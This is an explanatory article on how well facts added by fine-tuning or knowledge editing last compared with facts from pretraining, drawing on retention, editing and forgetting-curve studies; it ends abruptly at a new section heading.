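# How Durable Are Fine-Tuned Facts Compared with Knowledge from Pretraining?

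## What it means for a language model to hold a fact firmly

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest round of training, uses trillions of words of web pages, scientific papers and code. The model learns to link France with Paris, penicillin with Alexander Fleming, and a great many other such pairs, and it can later answer questions about them without looking anything up. Some of those facts go out of date, and others were wrong or missing from the start, so developers add or replace facts by training the finished model a little more. We call facts from the original corpus pretraining facts and those learned afterwards late-learned facts. Whether late-learned facts last as well as pretraining facts matters to anyone who wants to correct or update a model, and the answer depends a good deal on what "last" means.

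### How training puts a fact into the weights

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer (which many papers call the object). In "The capital of France is Paris", the subject is France, the relation is "capital of" and the answer is Paris. The subject and relation together make the prompt "The capital of France is", and the test is whether the model continues it with "Paris".

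Training works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If the text continues with "Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 1%, the loss is large. The model's weights are its adjustable numbers, often billions of them. For each weight, the program calculates which direction of change would have made "Paris" more likely, then moves the weight a small step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

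A fact exists in a language model only as a tendency of many weights, acting together, to raise one token's score after certain prompts. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which each token of the subject adds to or subtracts from the answer's score, in proportion to the token's attention weight. In its toy example, the token "John" in a person's name contributes −0.8 to the score of "Math" as that person's major, with an attention weight of 0.2. The same number applies to everyone named John, so learning what a different John studied would shift it, which illustrates how training on one fact can disturb another. According to *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025), many experiments suggest that full-sized models store facts mainly in their MLP layers, the blocks that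 process each token position separately. The same paper notes that a model cannot always retrieve what its weights encode when someone asks for it.

### Why probability and answer can come apart

Many experiments on this subject measure log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows more negative as the probability falls. Suppose a half-trained model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01 after "The capital of France is", a log-probability of −4.6. Further training makes "Paris" twenty times as likely, raising its probability to 0.20 and its log-probability to −1.6. But if "Lyon" has a probability of 0.35, a model that always outputs its most likely token still answers "Lyon", and a test that counts right answers records no learning.

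Measures of how firmly a model holds a fact can also disagree when the model forgets it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on twenty invented facts in sequence and then retested the earlier ones. In 54 cases, the model failed every held-out question about a fact, yet the statement of the fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned it. The researchers did not show that anyone could recover the answers. A lenient scoring rule can instead make a fact seem better learned than it is. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes the usual score for fact editing, which counts an edit as a success whenever the new answer has a lower loss than the old one. An edit could pass with the new answer at 2% probability and the old one at 1%, while the model outputs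 something else.

A model can assign a fact a high probability and still lose it in later training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that freshly edited facts had a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for pretraining facts, but the pretraining facts were retained better when training continued. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) also reports higher confidence in edited facts and treats it as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the edit has fitted its one training sentence too closely.

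### Ways of adding a fact, and how much data they use

Pretraining uses far more data than the training that follows it. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained their open models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts about 45 billion tokens in the later training that turned those models into assistants, less than one percent as much.

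Continued pretraining trains the model on more ordinary documents with the same next-token objective, usually from a narrower or better selection. The Olmo developers ran such a stage on 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Comparable stages can be much larger, totaling 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3, another open model, after 8 trillion tokens of pretraining.

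Fine-tuning trains a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset, often questions paired with model answers. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, published the volume and the peak learning rate of each stage for a model with 16 billion weights, which gives an idea of the proportions:

| Stage of Instella-MoE | Data | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens | 0.0004 |
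| Mid-training (more documents, mostly science and reasoning) | about 100 billion tokens | 0.0002 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.9 million examples | 0.0001 |
| Preference training (pairs of better and worse answers) | 150,000 pairs | 0.00000008 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 addition has only 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% as many. The user chooses how much data to train on.

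Knowledge editing targets a single fact and may need only one sentence. The best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, find the layers that matter most for recalling facts, then compute a change to their weights that makes the model give a new answer to the prompt. ROME makes a rank-one update to one layer. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can edit many facts at once; Wen and Zhang used it on ten at a time. Other methods train a second network to compute the change.

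### Three senses of durability

**Retention** is how much of a learned fact remains after further training on other material. To measure it, researchers collect facts that the model answers correctly, train it on unrelated material, and test it on the same facts again. Wen and Zhang removed from the later training data any text that shared a content word with their prompts or true answers, so that the new material could neither contradict a fact nor reinforce it. They counted a fact as retained if the first meaningful word the model produced, skipping words like "the", was correct. For pretraining facts, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) keeps a group of facts that the model knows well out of the fine-tuning data and counts any fall in accuracy on them as forgetting.

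A finer measure uses log-probability. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, define retainability as the fraction of the original gain that is left after a given number of training steps:

retainability = (log-probability now − log-probability before learning) / (peak log-probability − log-probability before learning)

A retainability of 1 means that the model has lost nothing since the peak, and 0 means that it has lost the whole gain. In the Paris example, the log-probability rose from −4.6 to −1.6. If later training lowers it to −3.1, retainability is one half, although the probability has dropped from 20% to about 4.5%. Two studies can therefore seem to disagree about how much a model forgot if one measures log-probability and the other measures the chance of a right answer.

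**Resistance to overwriting** is how well a fact withstands direct attempts to replace it. To test it in training, researchers train the model toward a counterfactual, a false replacement for the true answer. CounterFact, a widely used dataset, supplies pairs of true and false answers. Wen and Zhang give the example of "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by", with "Microsoft" as the true answer and "Apple" as the replacement. Researchers measure how many updates the model needs to switch answers, or what share of facts switch after a fixed amount of training. A good score for retention does not guarantee a good score here, because unrelated training disturbs a fact only by accident, while this training targets it directly. High resistance is also a drawback when a fact is out of date and needs to be replaced.

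A prompt can also contradict a fact without changing the model's weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested implanted false facts this way. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim was true, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Resistance to argument and resistance to further training need to be tested separately, because a result for one doesn't establish the other.

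**Usability** is whether the model can apply the fact under new wording and in reasoning. O'Neill and colleagues made up a metal, Zorvathine, that melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model that has learned this should be able to state it however the question is worded. It should also say that cooling solid Zorvathine will melt it, and that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. The last inference is the hardest, because the model has to combine the new fact with what it already knew about liquid nitrogen. The researchers graded each answer twice. Strict grading required the correct conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only contained the relevant fact. A large difference between the two scores indicates that the model can recite the fact but not use it. Slocum and colleagues tested a use further from the original statement. After implanting the false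 claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and checked the temperature in it.

Even plain recall depends on how it is tested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used standard editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. The success rate was about 96% in tests like those of earlier editing research, but averaged 38.5% under ordinary question answering. The earlier tests hid most of the model's mistakes because they supplied the correct answer up to that point at each step and cut off the output at the correct answer's length. Producing an answer is also a different ability from recognizing a correct one, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that the two emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families.

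Yang and colleagues set out the standard measures for knowledge editing: reliability (the edit works), generalization (it works for paraphrases), locality (unrelated facts stay the same) and portability (the model can reason with the new fact). These describe the model right after the edit, before any further training, so a method can do well on all four and still produce facts that soon fade when training resumes.

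### What else differs besides timing

A pretraining fact usually differs from a late-learned one in at least five respects besides when it was learned. If the pretraining fact proves sturdier, that alone doesn't show that learning it earlier made it so.

- **Number of exposures.** A pretraining corpus may state that Paris is the capital of France many thousands of times, while an edit may use one sentence and O'Neill and colleagues used at most 24 examples per fact. The imbalance can also run the other way. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 machine-written documents to implant a single claim, far more than an obscure pretraining fact is likely to get. Counting exposures does not settle the matter, though: *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks mentions of entities through a model's pretraining, concludes that frequency alone does not determine which facts the model learns and forgets.

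- **Variety of wording.** Pretraining presents a fact in news stories, tables, quizzes and passing remarks. Editing methods typically rely on a single phrasing, and Wen and Zhang suggest this as one reason why edited facts fade.

- **Learning rate.** Larger steps teach faster and also disturb more of what is already there. Chang and colleagues saw facts fade more slowly at a late checkpoint of pretraining than at earlier ones, which looked like an effect of the model's maturity. When they repeated the test with the same constant learning rate at every checkpoint, the advantage disappeared.

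- **Which weights change.** Pretraining adjusts all of them, LoRA a small addition, ROME one layer. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning in most uses after pretraining. Equal performance on the new task does not mean an equal effect on old knowledge, however. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* shows that the two methods leave differently structured weight matrices, and that LoRA forgets less.

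- **Conflict with earlier knowledge.** A new fact about an unknown village has nothing to displace. "The capital of France is Lyon" has to beat an answer that the model already gives. Slocum and colleagues sort their false claims by this kind of plausibility, from events after the model's training data ends to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

These differences tend to occur together. Wen and Zhang's edited facts were all false replacements for answers the model already gave, and the editing methods wrote most of them into one or a few layers. Their pretraining facts were true and unedited. The comparison also included only pretraining facts that the model already answered with a clear margin over the second choice, which excluded facts that appeared in pretraining but that the model later lost. The result is still informative about how edits fare in practice, but it cannot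 isolate the effect of timing.

Matching the number of training steps is not enough either. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 steps on one repeated sentence moved the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, so what looks like an effect of wording may partly be an effect of how far the weights moved.

A fair comparison would hold all this fixed and change only when the model sees the fact. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far. The researchers gave each model exactly one pass over the same body of text about music, varying how much of it came during pretraining and how much in a separate stage afterwards. They then fine-tuned every model on chemistry in the same way and measured how well it retained the music text. Scores before the chemistry stage were a poor guide to scores after it, so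 testing a model right after it learns something cannot replace a test of retention. The experiment measures average loss on a whole domain of text, which may hide what happens to any single fact. It also doesn't fully isolate timing, because the early portion of the music text was mixed with general web pages while the late portion came by itself.

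## Direct comparisons of late-learned and pretraining facts

Few experiments follow individual late-learned and pretraining facts through the same later training, and most of those add the new facts by knowledge editing instead of broader fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang made the most direct comparison, counting how many edited facts and how many pretraining facts a model still answered correctly after the later training.

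### Edited and pretraining facts in the same model

Wen and Zhang tested GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, and the newer Llama3-8B. For each model, they chose 50 facts to edit and 100 pretraining facts to leave unedited. A fact qualified only if its true answer had a probability at least 0.1 higher than the second most likely token. On GPT-2 XL they compared four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, in which a second network computes the weight changes. They continued editing until the loss fell below a threshold, so every edit worked at first.

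The edited models then went through one of four kinds of training:

- 60,000 samples of ordinary web text
- 3,000 structured facts from CounterFact that the model had got wrong, now with their true answers
- 25,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative
- 10,000 instructions with model answers

Training on each task stopped once a model reached a fixed level of performance, so that every model learned roughly the same amount from it, even if some took longer.

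On GPT-2 XL, editing alone cut accuracy on the pretraining facts from 100% to about 80%, which is a large side effect for such small changes. Accuracy then stayed near 80% through all four kinds of training. The edited facts started at 100% and usually ended below the pretraining facts. On Llama3-8B, Wen and Zhang tested three editing methods followed by training on instructions:

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Pretraining facts retained |
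|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Single-layer fine-tuning | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

With 50 edited facts, a ten-point difference between two methods could be chance. The 45-point gap for ROME is too large for that.

The pretraining facts look more stable than they are because editing had already removed some of them before the later training began. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned unedited models, a similar share of pretraining facts survived, so later training can remove them too. Perhaps a fifth of the pretraining facts were weakly held and were lost to whichever came first, editing or fine-tuning. MALMEN's edits tied with the pretraining facts, but nearly a fifth of the edits were lost during the later training, whereas the losses among pretraining facts had occurred during editing.

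MALMEN was also the main exception on GPT-2 XL. Its edits survived about as well as pretraining facts after further training on web text, classification and instructions, but worse after training on structured facts. ROME's and MEMIT's edits survived worst after the first three kinds of training, yet ROME's survived best of all after structured facts. Wen and Zhang suspect that the format matters, since ROME attaches the new answer to a bare CounterFact prompt and the structured data consists of similar prompts. The choice of layers could also explain part of MALMEN's success. They applied MALMEN to the last six layers of GPT-2 XL and the other methods to layers 1 to 8, so the effects of method and layer cannot be separated in this experiment.

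### Why confidence is a poor guide to retention

One of the edits changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL gave "Microsoft" a probability of 0.258, ahead of "Nokia" at 0.201. After a ROME edit, "Apple" had 0.992 and "Microsoft" less than 0.001. Wen and Zhang then trained the model on the filtered web text. After 0.4 epochs (passes through the training data), or about 94 updates, the probability of "Apple" had fallen to 0.297. After 0.8 epochs "Intel" had overtaken it, and after 1.2 epochs "Apple" was at 0.049. "Microsoft" did not return to the top three.

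The edited answer had almost four times the probability of the original one, but the model lost it after little more than one pass of training on unrelated text. Output confidence does not measure durability because it describes the model only at its current weights, and retention depends on how quickly the answer's probability falls when those weights change.

The editing procedure also contributed to the model's high confidence in the edits. Single-layer fine-tuning stopped at a loss of 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of 99%. Pretraining sets no such target for any one sentence and leaves some probability on other reasonable continuations, such as "the", which had a probability of 0.107 in the Windows Mobile example. A developer who protected only the least confident facts during later training would have protected the pretrained facts here, although the edits needed protection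 more.

### Freezing layers to protect an edit

If later training destroys an edit by changing the layer that holds it, freezing that layer should help preserve the edit. Wen and Zhang tested this on GPT-2 XL with edits in early layers. They trained only the layers above the 10th, 20th, 30th or 40th, and the edits survived better as they raised this cutoff. When they trained only the layers above the 40th, the edits survived as well as the pretraining facts. In a second test, they trained a window of five layers and froze the rest. Edits survived least well when the window was centered on the edited layer, while pretraining facts survived about equally well wherever the window was.

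Freezing layers left fewer to train, so the model needed more passes through the data to learn the same task. If a model has many edits, freezing the edited layers may leave none to train.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found no such protection in a larger experiment, reported in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*. They made 100 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, a method designed to change the weights only in directions that existing knowledge does not use. The edits' success rate was 96% before later training and 98% after training on all layers. It fell to 66% when the researchers trained only the edited layers, and to 72% when they trained only the other layers. They suggest that training fewer layers makes each trained layer change more.

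However, the 98% baseline is doubtful, because in the paper's main results the same combination of model, editing method, dataset and number of edits ended between 48% and 66% after training on all layers. The two experiments also froze different parts of the model. Wen and Zhang's best setting froze everything up to the 40th layer, so the edited layer kept receiving the same input. Cheng and colleagues trained the layers before the edited ones as well, which changes that input, and an edit tuned to one input pattern may then stop working. Freezing only the edited layer therefore does not reliably preserve edits.

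### Which edits disappear

Cheng and colleagues tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training, with up to 10,000 edits in one model. Edits usually decayed, but by widely varying amounts. In Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, LoRA training on commonsense questions cut the edit success rate from 93.2% to 50.5%. In GPT-J, a model of similar size, with 1,000 MEMIT edits, full fine-tuning on the same kind of questions cut it only from 99.1% to 98.7%. The experiment had no matched group of pretraining facts, so it doesn't show whether edits fade faster than pretraining facts would have in the same runs.

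The scoring rule made a large difference. LoRA training after 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J lowered the edits' success rate by 30 points on zsRE, a question-answering dataset, but by less than 5 points on CounterFact. To pass on zsRE, the new answer must be the model's most likely output, while on CounterFact it only has to be more likely than the old answer. A stable average can also hide changes in which edits work. In one GPT-J run on CounterFact, the success rate rose from 98.9% to 99.2%, although 3.5% of the working edits stopped working and others that had failed at first began to work.

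Reading through examples, Cheng and colleagues noticed that the surviving edits tended to have common words as answers, such as "English", "Islam" and "piano", while edits with rarer answers, such as "Lecanorales" (an order of fungi), disappeared more often. The pattern is plausible, since later training is more likely to reinforce common words, but the evidence is weak. The other two erased answers they print, "Poland" and "Philadelphia", are not rare.

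In a comparison of 20 prompts for edits that lasted and 20 for edits that vanished, the edits that vanished had changed the model's internal activations less in the first place. This fits the other measurements, in which later fine-tuning moved the activations much further than editing had and could easily overwhelm a small change.

### What learning new facts does to old ones

The belief that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts owes much to an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first measured how well PaLM 2-S, a Google model, already knew the answers to a large set of questions. They asked each question with ten prompts, and for each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. A fact was "highly known" if the most likely answer was right for all ten prompts, and "unknown"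 if none of the answers, including the samples, was right.

They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, and it learned the unknown ones much more slowly. When performance on separate test questions peaked, after five to ten epochs, the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small share of the unknown ones.

Longer training eventually taught it the unknown facts, at the expense of pretraining facts. Gekhman and colleagues measured the damage with training sets of equal size that each contained a single category of fact:

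| Facts in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy on other highly known facts at the early peak | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Each row had the same number of examples and final number of epochs, so training length alone cannot explain the difference. The damage also extended to kinds of questions absent from the fine-tuning data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points to a possible mechanism found in other research, in which learning new facts makes their answers more probable even in unrelated contexts, where they can displace correct answers.

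These results also help explain why pretraining facts held up so well in Wen and Zhang's experiment. Their structured task taught GPT-2 XL facts it had previously got wrong, but training stopped once the model answered 70% of a sample correctly. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues saw little loss at their early stopping point, but heavy losses when they continued training until the model had learned every example. Although their experiment controlled well for the amount of data, it did not test how long the newly learned facts would last.

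### Partly known facts and continued exposure

Pretraining can leave traces of a fact even when the fact is missing from a model's answers. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested whether such traces help in later training, using codes from biomedical catalogs, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. They counted a code as latent knowledge if Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced it at least once in 50 random samples before fine-tuning.

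The researchers used LoRA to teach the model 800 codes from one catalog, with five wordings of each prompt. They recorded the epoch at which it first gave each correct code and applied survival analysis, which models the time until an event. The model learned codes it had latent knowledge of after 2.9 epochs on average, compared with 11.4 for the rest. After adjusting for how common the terms and codes were in the medical literature, the researchers found that the model was about 2.7 times as likely to learn a code at any given point in training if it had latent knowledge of it.

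The distinction between fine-tuned and pretraining facts is not sharp. Some facts that a model seems to learn in fine-tuning were already partly in the model, and fine-tuning only made them the most likely answer. In a second catalog, the model began to give 22 of 379 correct codes that the researchers had left out of the training data, mostly ones for which it had latent knowledge.

However, latent knowledge did not seem to protect facts from loss. In the second catalog, the model answered 43 codes correctly before any fine-tuning, but got 24 of them wrong at least once during 20 epochs. The 22 that were in the training data had about one tenth the risk of loss of the 21 that were not (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). The estimated risk ratio for latent knowledge was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 4.65).

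That interval is wide enough to include both strong protection and serious harm. The experiment was also a weak test because the 43 facts probably differed little in latent knowledge. A model that already gives the right code as its most likely answer will usually produce it in 50 samples too. The benefit of continued exposure is much clearer. Having been learned in pretraining did not protect these facts when the model went on to learn hundreds of similar-looking codes, but further practice did.

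### Facts learned by ordinary fine-tuning

In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) taught a model new facts through ordinary fine-tuning rather than editing. They trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 unfamiliar question-and-answer pairs until it answered all of them correctly, trained it on a second dataset, and then retested it on the original pairs.

Retention depended heavily on the second dataset. For questions from TriviaQA, a quiz collection, it averaged 39.8% after training on other facts and 57.9% after training on mathematics, code or conversation. Individual datasets did not always follow that pattern, and retention was only 9.4% after training on one set of school mathematics problems. The researchers always trained on the second dataset to near-perfect accuracy to cause as much forgetting as possible, so these figures are closer to a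 worst case than to normal practice.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues also tested TriviaQA facts that the model had known before any fine-tuning. Set beside the newly learned ones, they give a result quite unlike Wen and Zhang's:

| Later training data | Newly learned facts retained | Pretraining facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (facts) | 4.3% | 16.5% |
| EntityQuestions (facts) | 40.5% | 20.7% |
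| WebQA (facts) | 68.6% | 40.4% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 9.4% | 24.7% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 87.6% | 26.7% |
| EvolCode (code) | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| APPS (code) | 70.4% | 21.9% |
| UltraChat (conversation) | 67.6% | 56.6% |

The pretraining facts did worse in six of the eight cases. On PopQA, a set of questions about less famous people and things, they did worse in seven of eight.

The comparison is unfair, though, because the model had practiced the newly learned facts in exactly the form of the later test, until the loss was below 0.0001. It had no such practice with the pretraining facts, so it may have gotten some of them wrong because of the format and not because it had lost the fact. Batch sizes also differed, with 128 examples per update in the runs with pretraining facts and 32 in the others. Still, these results are evidence against any general rule that pretraining facts outlast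 late-learned ones. With enough drilling, a model can do better on late-learned facts when the test repeats the training question.

When Chen and colleagues mixed general text into the later training on facts, retention improved for both kinds of fact. After training on LAMA, it rose from 4.3% to 90.1% for the newly learned TriviaQA facts and from 16.5% to 55.9% for the pretraining facts. The general text had almost no overlap with the questions, so the gains did not come simply from seeing the answers again.

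A simplified calculation in the paper shows how this can happen. Let g_old be the gradient of the loss on the old facts, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let g_new be the same for the later data. One small training step on the later data changes the loss on the old facts by about

change in old loss ≈ −(learning rate) × (g_new · g_old)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on the old facts rises. Mixing in other text changes the direction of g_new, which can reduce the conflict. The formula has no term for when the model learned the old facts, so timing can matter only through its effect on the weights, and therefore on the gradients. In a related result, O'Neill and colleagues found that retention of invented facts depended mainly on how they trained the model on later facts.

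The learning rate also appears in the formula, and it complicates comparisons between experiments. Chen and colleagues repeated their test on Mistral-7B at one fifth of the learning rate. After training on the three sets of facts at the top of the table, Mistral retained 83.2% of its newly learned TriviaQA facts, compared with 37.8% for Llama. Because both the model and the learning rate changed, it is unclear from this comparison which caused the difference.

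*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) isolates the effect of such settings on a model's general abilities. In one case, changing only the learning rate and batch size turned a 33-point loss in earlier abilities into a gain of about half a point, and the model also improved more on the new task. Batch size alone may therefore explain some of the difference between the two columns for TriviaQA. Wen and Zhang's comparison avoids this problem because their edited and pretraining facts were in the same model during the same training.

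## How repeated exposure builds a fact during pretraining

Chen and colleagues could train a model on new facts until the loss was almost zero, but most facts in pretraining are not repeated so intensively. A fact may appear in one batch and not again for billions of tokens, so the model has to retain some trace of it in between. The standard account comes from Chang and colleagues, who inserted invented facts into an ordinary pretraining run and measured how much the model learned and forgot at every step.

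### What a single exposure does

Chang and colleagues used OLMo, an open model whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. This let them resume pretraining partway through, almost as if it had never stopped. They used the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, starting from checkpoints taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

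GPT-4 wrote 120 encyclopedia-style passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars led by a politician named Zorgon. The model was trained on 40 of the passages once, another 40 ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart, and the remaining 40 ten times with new wording each time. Each step covered about 4 million tokens, so each passage was a tiny part of its batch. After these first 1,000 steps, the model trained on ordinary text for 1,500 more.

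The model had to predict the endings of 15 test sentences for each passage. Five tested memorization by repeating sentences from the passage exactly. Five tested semantic generalization by stating the same facts in other words. The last five tested composition, which requires combining information from several sentences.

Each exposure raised the log-probability of the correct endings almost immediately, but it then fell as training moved on to other text. If the next exposure came before the gain had disappeared, it added to what was left. The rise was largest for exact sentences and smallest for composition.

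Chang and colleagues define **effectivity**, the size of this rise, as the log-probability at its peak minus the log-probability just before the exposure. They look for the peak within the next 50 steps because the training algorithm carries part of each update over into later steps. Effectivity was higher in the larger model, but it was no higher after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion. They suggest that long pretraining helps because it exposes the model to more facts more often, rather than because the model learns more from each exposure.

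### How fast the gain fades

Retainability, the share of the gain still left, fell in a nearly straight line when the researchers plotted it against the logarithm of t, the number of steps since the last peak:

change in retainability ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

The decay constant a is the share of its gain that a fact loses each time the number of steps grows tenfold. With a decay constant of 0.25, a fact loses 25 percentage points of its gain between steps 10 and 100, and another 25 between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and then slows down, much as it does in people. The logarithm has to be base 10, because the paper's appendix puts complete loss at a log of around 11, which in base 10 is 100 billion tokens, or about 24,000 steps. With natural logarithms it would be about 60,000 tokens, less than a single batch.

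For the 7-billion-weight model, the decay constants were:

| Training text | Test | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical each time | Memorization | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Identical each time | Semantic generalization | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Identical each time | Composition | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased each time | Memorization | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
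| Paraphrased each time | Semantic generalization | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased each time | Composition | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Facts learned from paraphrased text faded more slowly than facts learned from identical text in seven of the nine comparisons. Identical text produced larger gains, but the two had reached a similar level by step 2,000.

However, the advantage of paraphrasing depended on batch size. When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the decay constants ranged from 0.24 to 0.32, and paraphrased text no longer faded more slowly. Effectivity was higher with the small batch, but so were most of the decay constants. For paraphrased facts at the middle checkpoint, tested in new wording, the estimated number of tokens before complete loss fell from 87 billion to about 2.5 billion.

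That 35-fold drop overstates the change, because each step with the small batch covers only one sixteenth as many tokens. In steps, the point of complete loss moved from about 20,800 to 9,400. The researchers also reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past updates, and the reset made the first steps unstable. Still, fine-tuning often uses small batches, so batch size alone may account for some of the fragility of late-learned facts.

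### When exposures are too far apart

If the gain from an exposure keeps shrinking, it eventually disappears. Chang and colleagues conclude that there is a **learnability threshold**, an interval between exposures beyond which a model never learns a fact, because it loses each gain before the next exposure.

For paraphrased facts at the middle checkpoint, tested in new wording, a is 0.23 and the line reaches zero at about 20,800 steps. The fraction left after t steps is then

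retainability ≈ 0.23 · log₁₀(20,800 / t)

Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 1%, each exposure adds 0.2 to its log-probability, and each gain fades separately along this curve.

- **Fact A appears every 100 steps.** When the second exposure comes, 53% of the first gain is left. Just before the eleventh, what remains of the first ten gains adds up to 0.76, which makes the probability about 2%. After some 21,000 steps the total levels off at around 4.1, since old gains now run out as fast as new ones arrive. The probability is then about 59%, and the model answers correctly.
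- **Fact B appears every 30,000 steps.** Each gain is gone after 20,800 steps, so the probability is back at 1% before the next exposure. Training ten times as long gives ten times as many exposures and the same result.

Under the same assumptions, a fact that appears every 1,000 steps would level off at a probability of only 1.4%. That interval is well within the threshold, but the model still would not give the answer. The threshold is therefore the minimum exposure needed to retain anything, and a model needs much more frequent exposure to answer correctly.

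The threshold is uncertain. Chang and colleagues tracked forgetting for about 1,500 steps and extended the line to a point nearly 14 times further out. They call the relationship a power law, but a true power-law curve would flatten out without ever reaching zero, so there would be no such threshold. They also caution that the real threshold probably varies with the number of related or conflicting facts in the corpus. The invented passages may also be atypical. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition*, point out that many of them involve futuristic scenarios such as interstellar travel.

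### Later tests of the decay curve

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tracks forgetting for much longer, using documents that an OLMo 2 model saw exactly once. The researchers scored the documents at checkpoints 1,000 updates apart and compared the results with a control run. The share of the peak effect that remained was 68% after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Testing only at the end of training would have missed this forgetting.

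Using the midpoints of those ranges, we get a loss of about 55 percentage points per tenfold increase in time over the first interval and 45 over the second. The decline is close to a straight line on a logarithmic time scale, and closer to that than to a true power law. A line through the last two figures would reach zero at around 37,000 updates, the same order of magnitude as Chang and colleagues' threshold.

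The speed of forgetting is harder to compare. The first measurement came on average about 500 updates after the exposure, when much of the initial drop had already happened, so the true percentages are lower. The longest delays come only from documents inserted early in the run, when the learning rate was different. The scores also measure how well the model predicts a whole document, not how well it recalls a particular fact in it.

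If forgetting between exposures matters, a model should remember less when the same number of exposures is spread over a longer run. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 256 copies each of book passages, invented biographies and test questions into pretraining data. They trained models with 8 billion weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, using the same inserted texts. In nearly all tests, the model trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies to memorize a text equally well. In separate runs, when text appeared only in the first quarter of training, smaller models had forgotten it by the end.

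These results fit the decay account, but they don't prove that the longer gaps caused the difference, because a larger corpus also contains more text that competes for the same weights. How usable a fact is also depends on the prompt, not just the number of copies. With 16 copies of a biography in the smaller corpus, the larger model could pick out a missing detail almost every time if the prompt supplied the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

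### Rare facts in real training data

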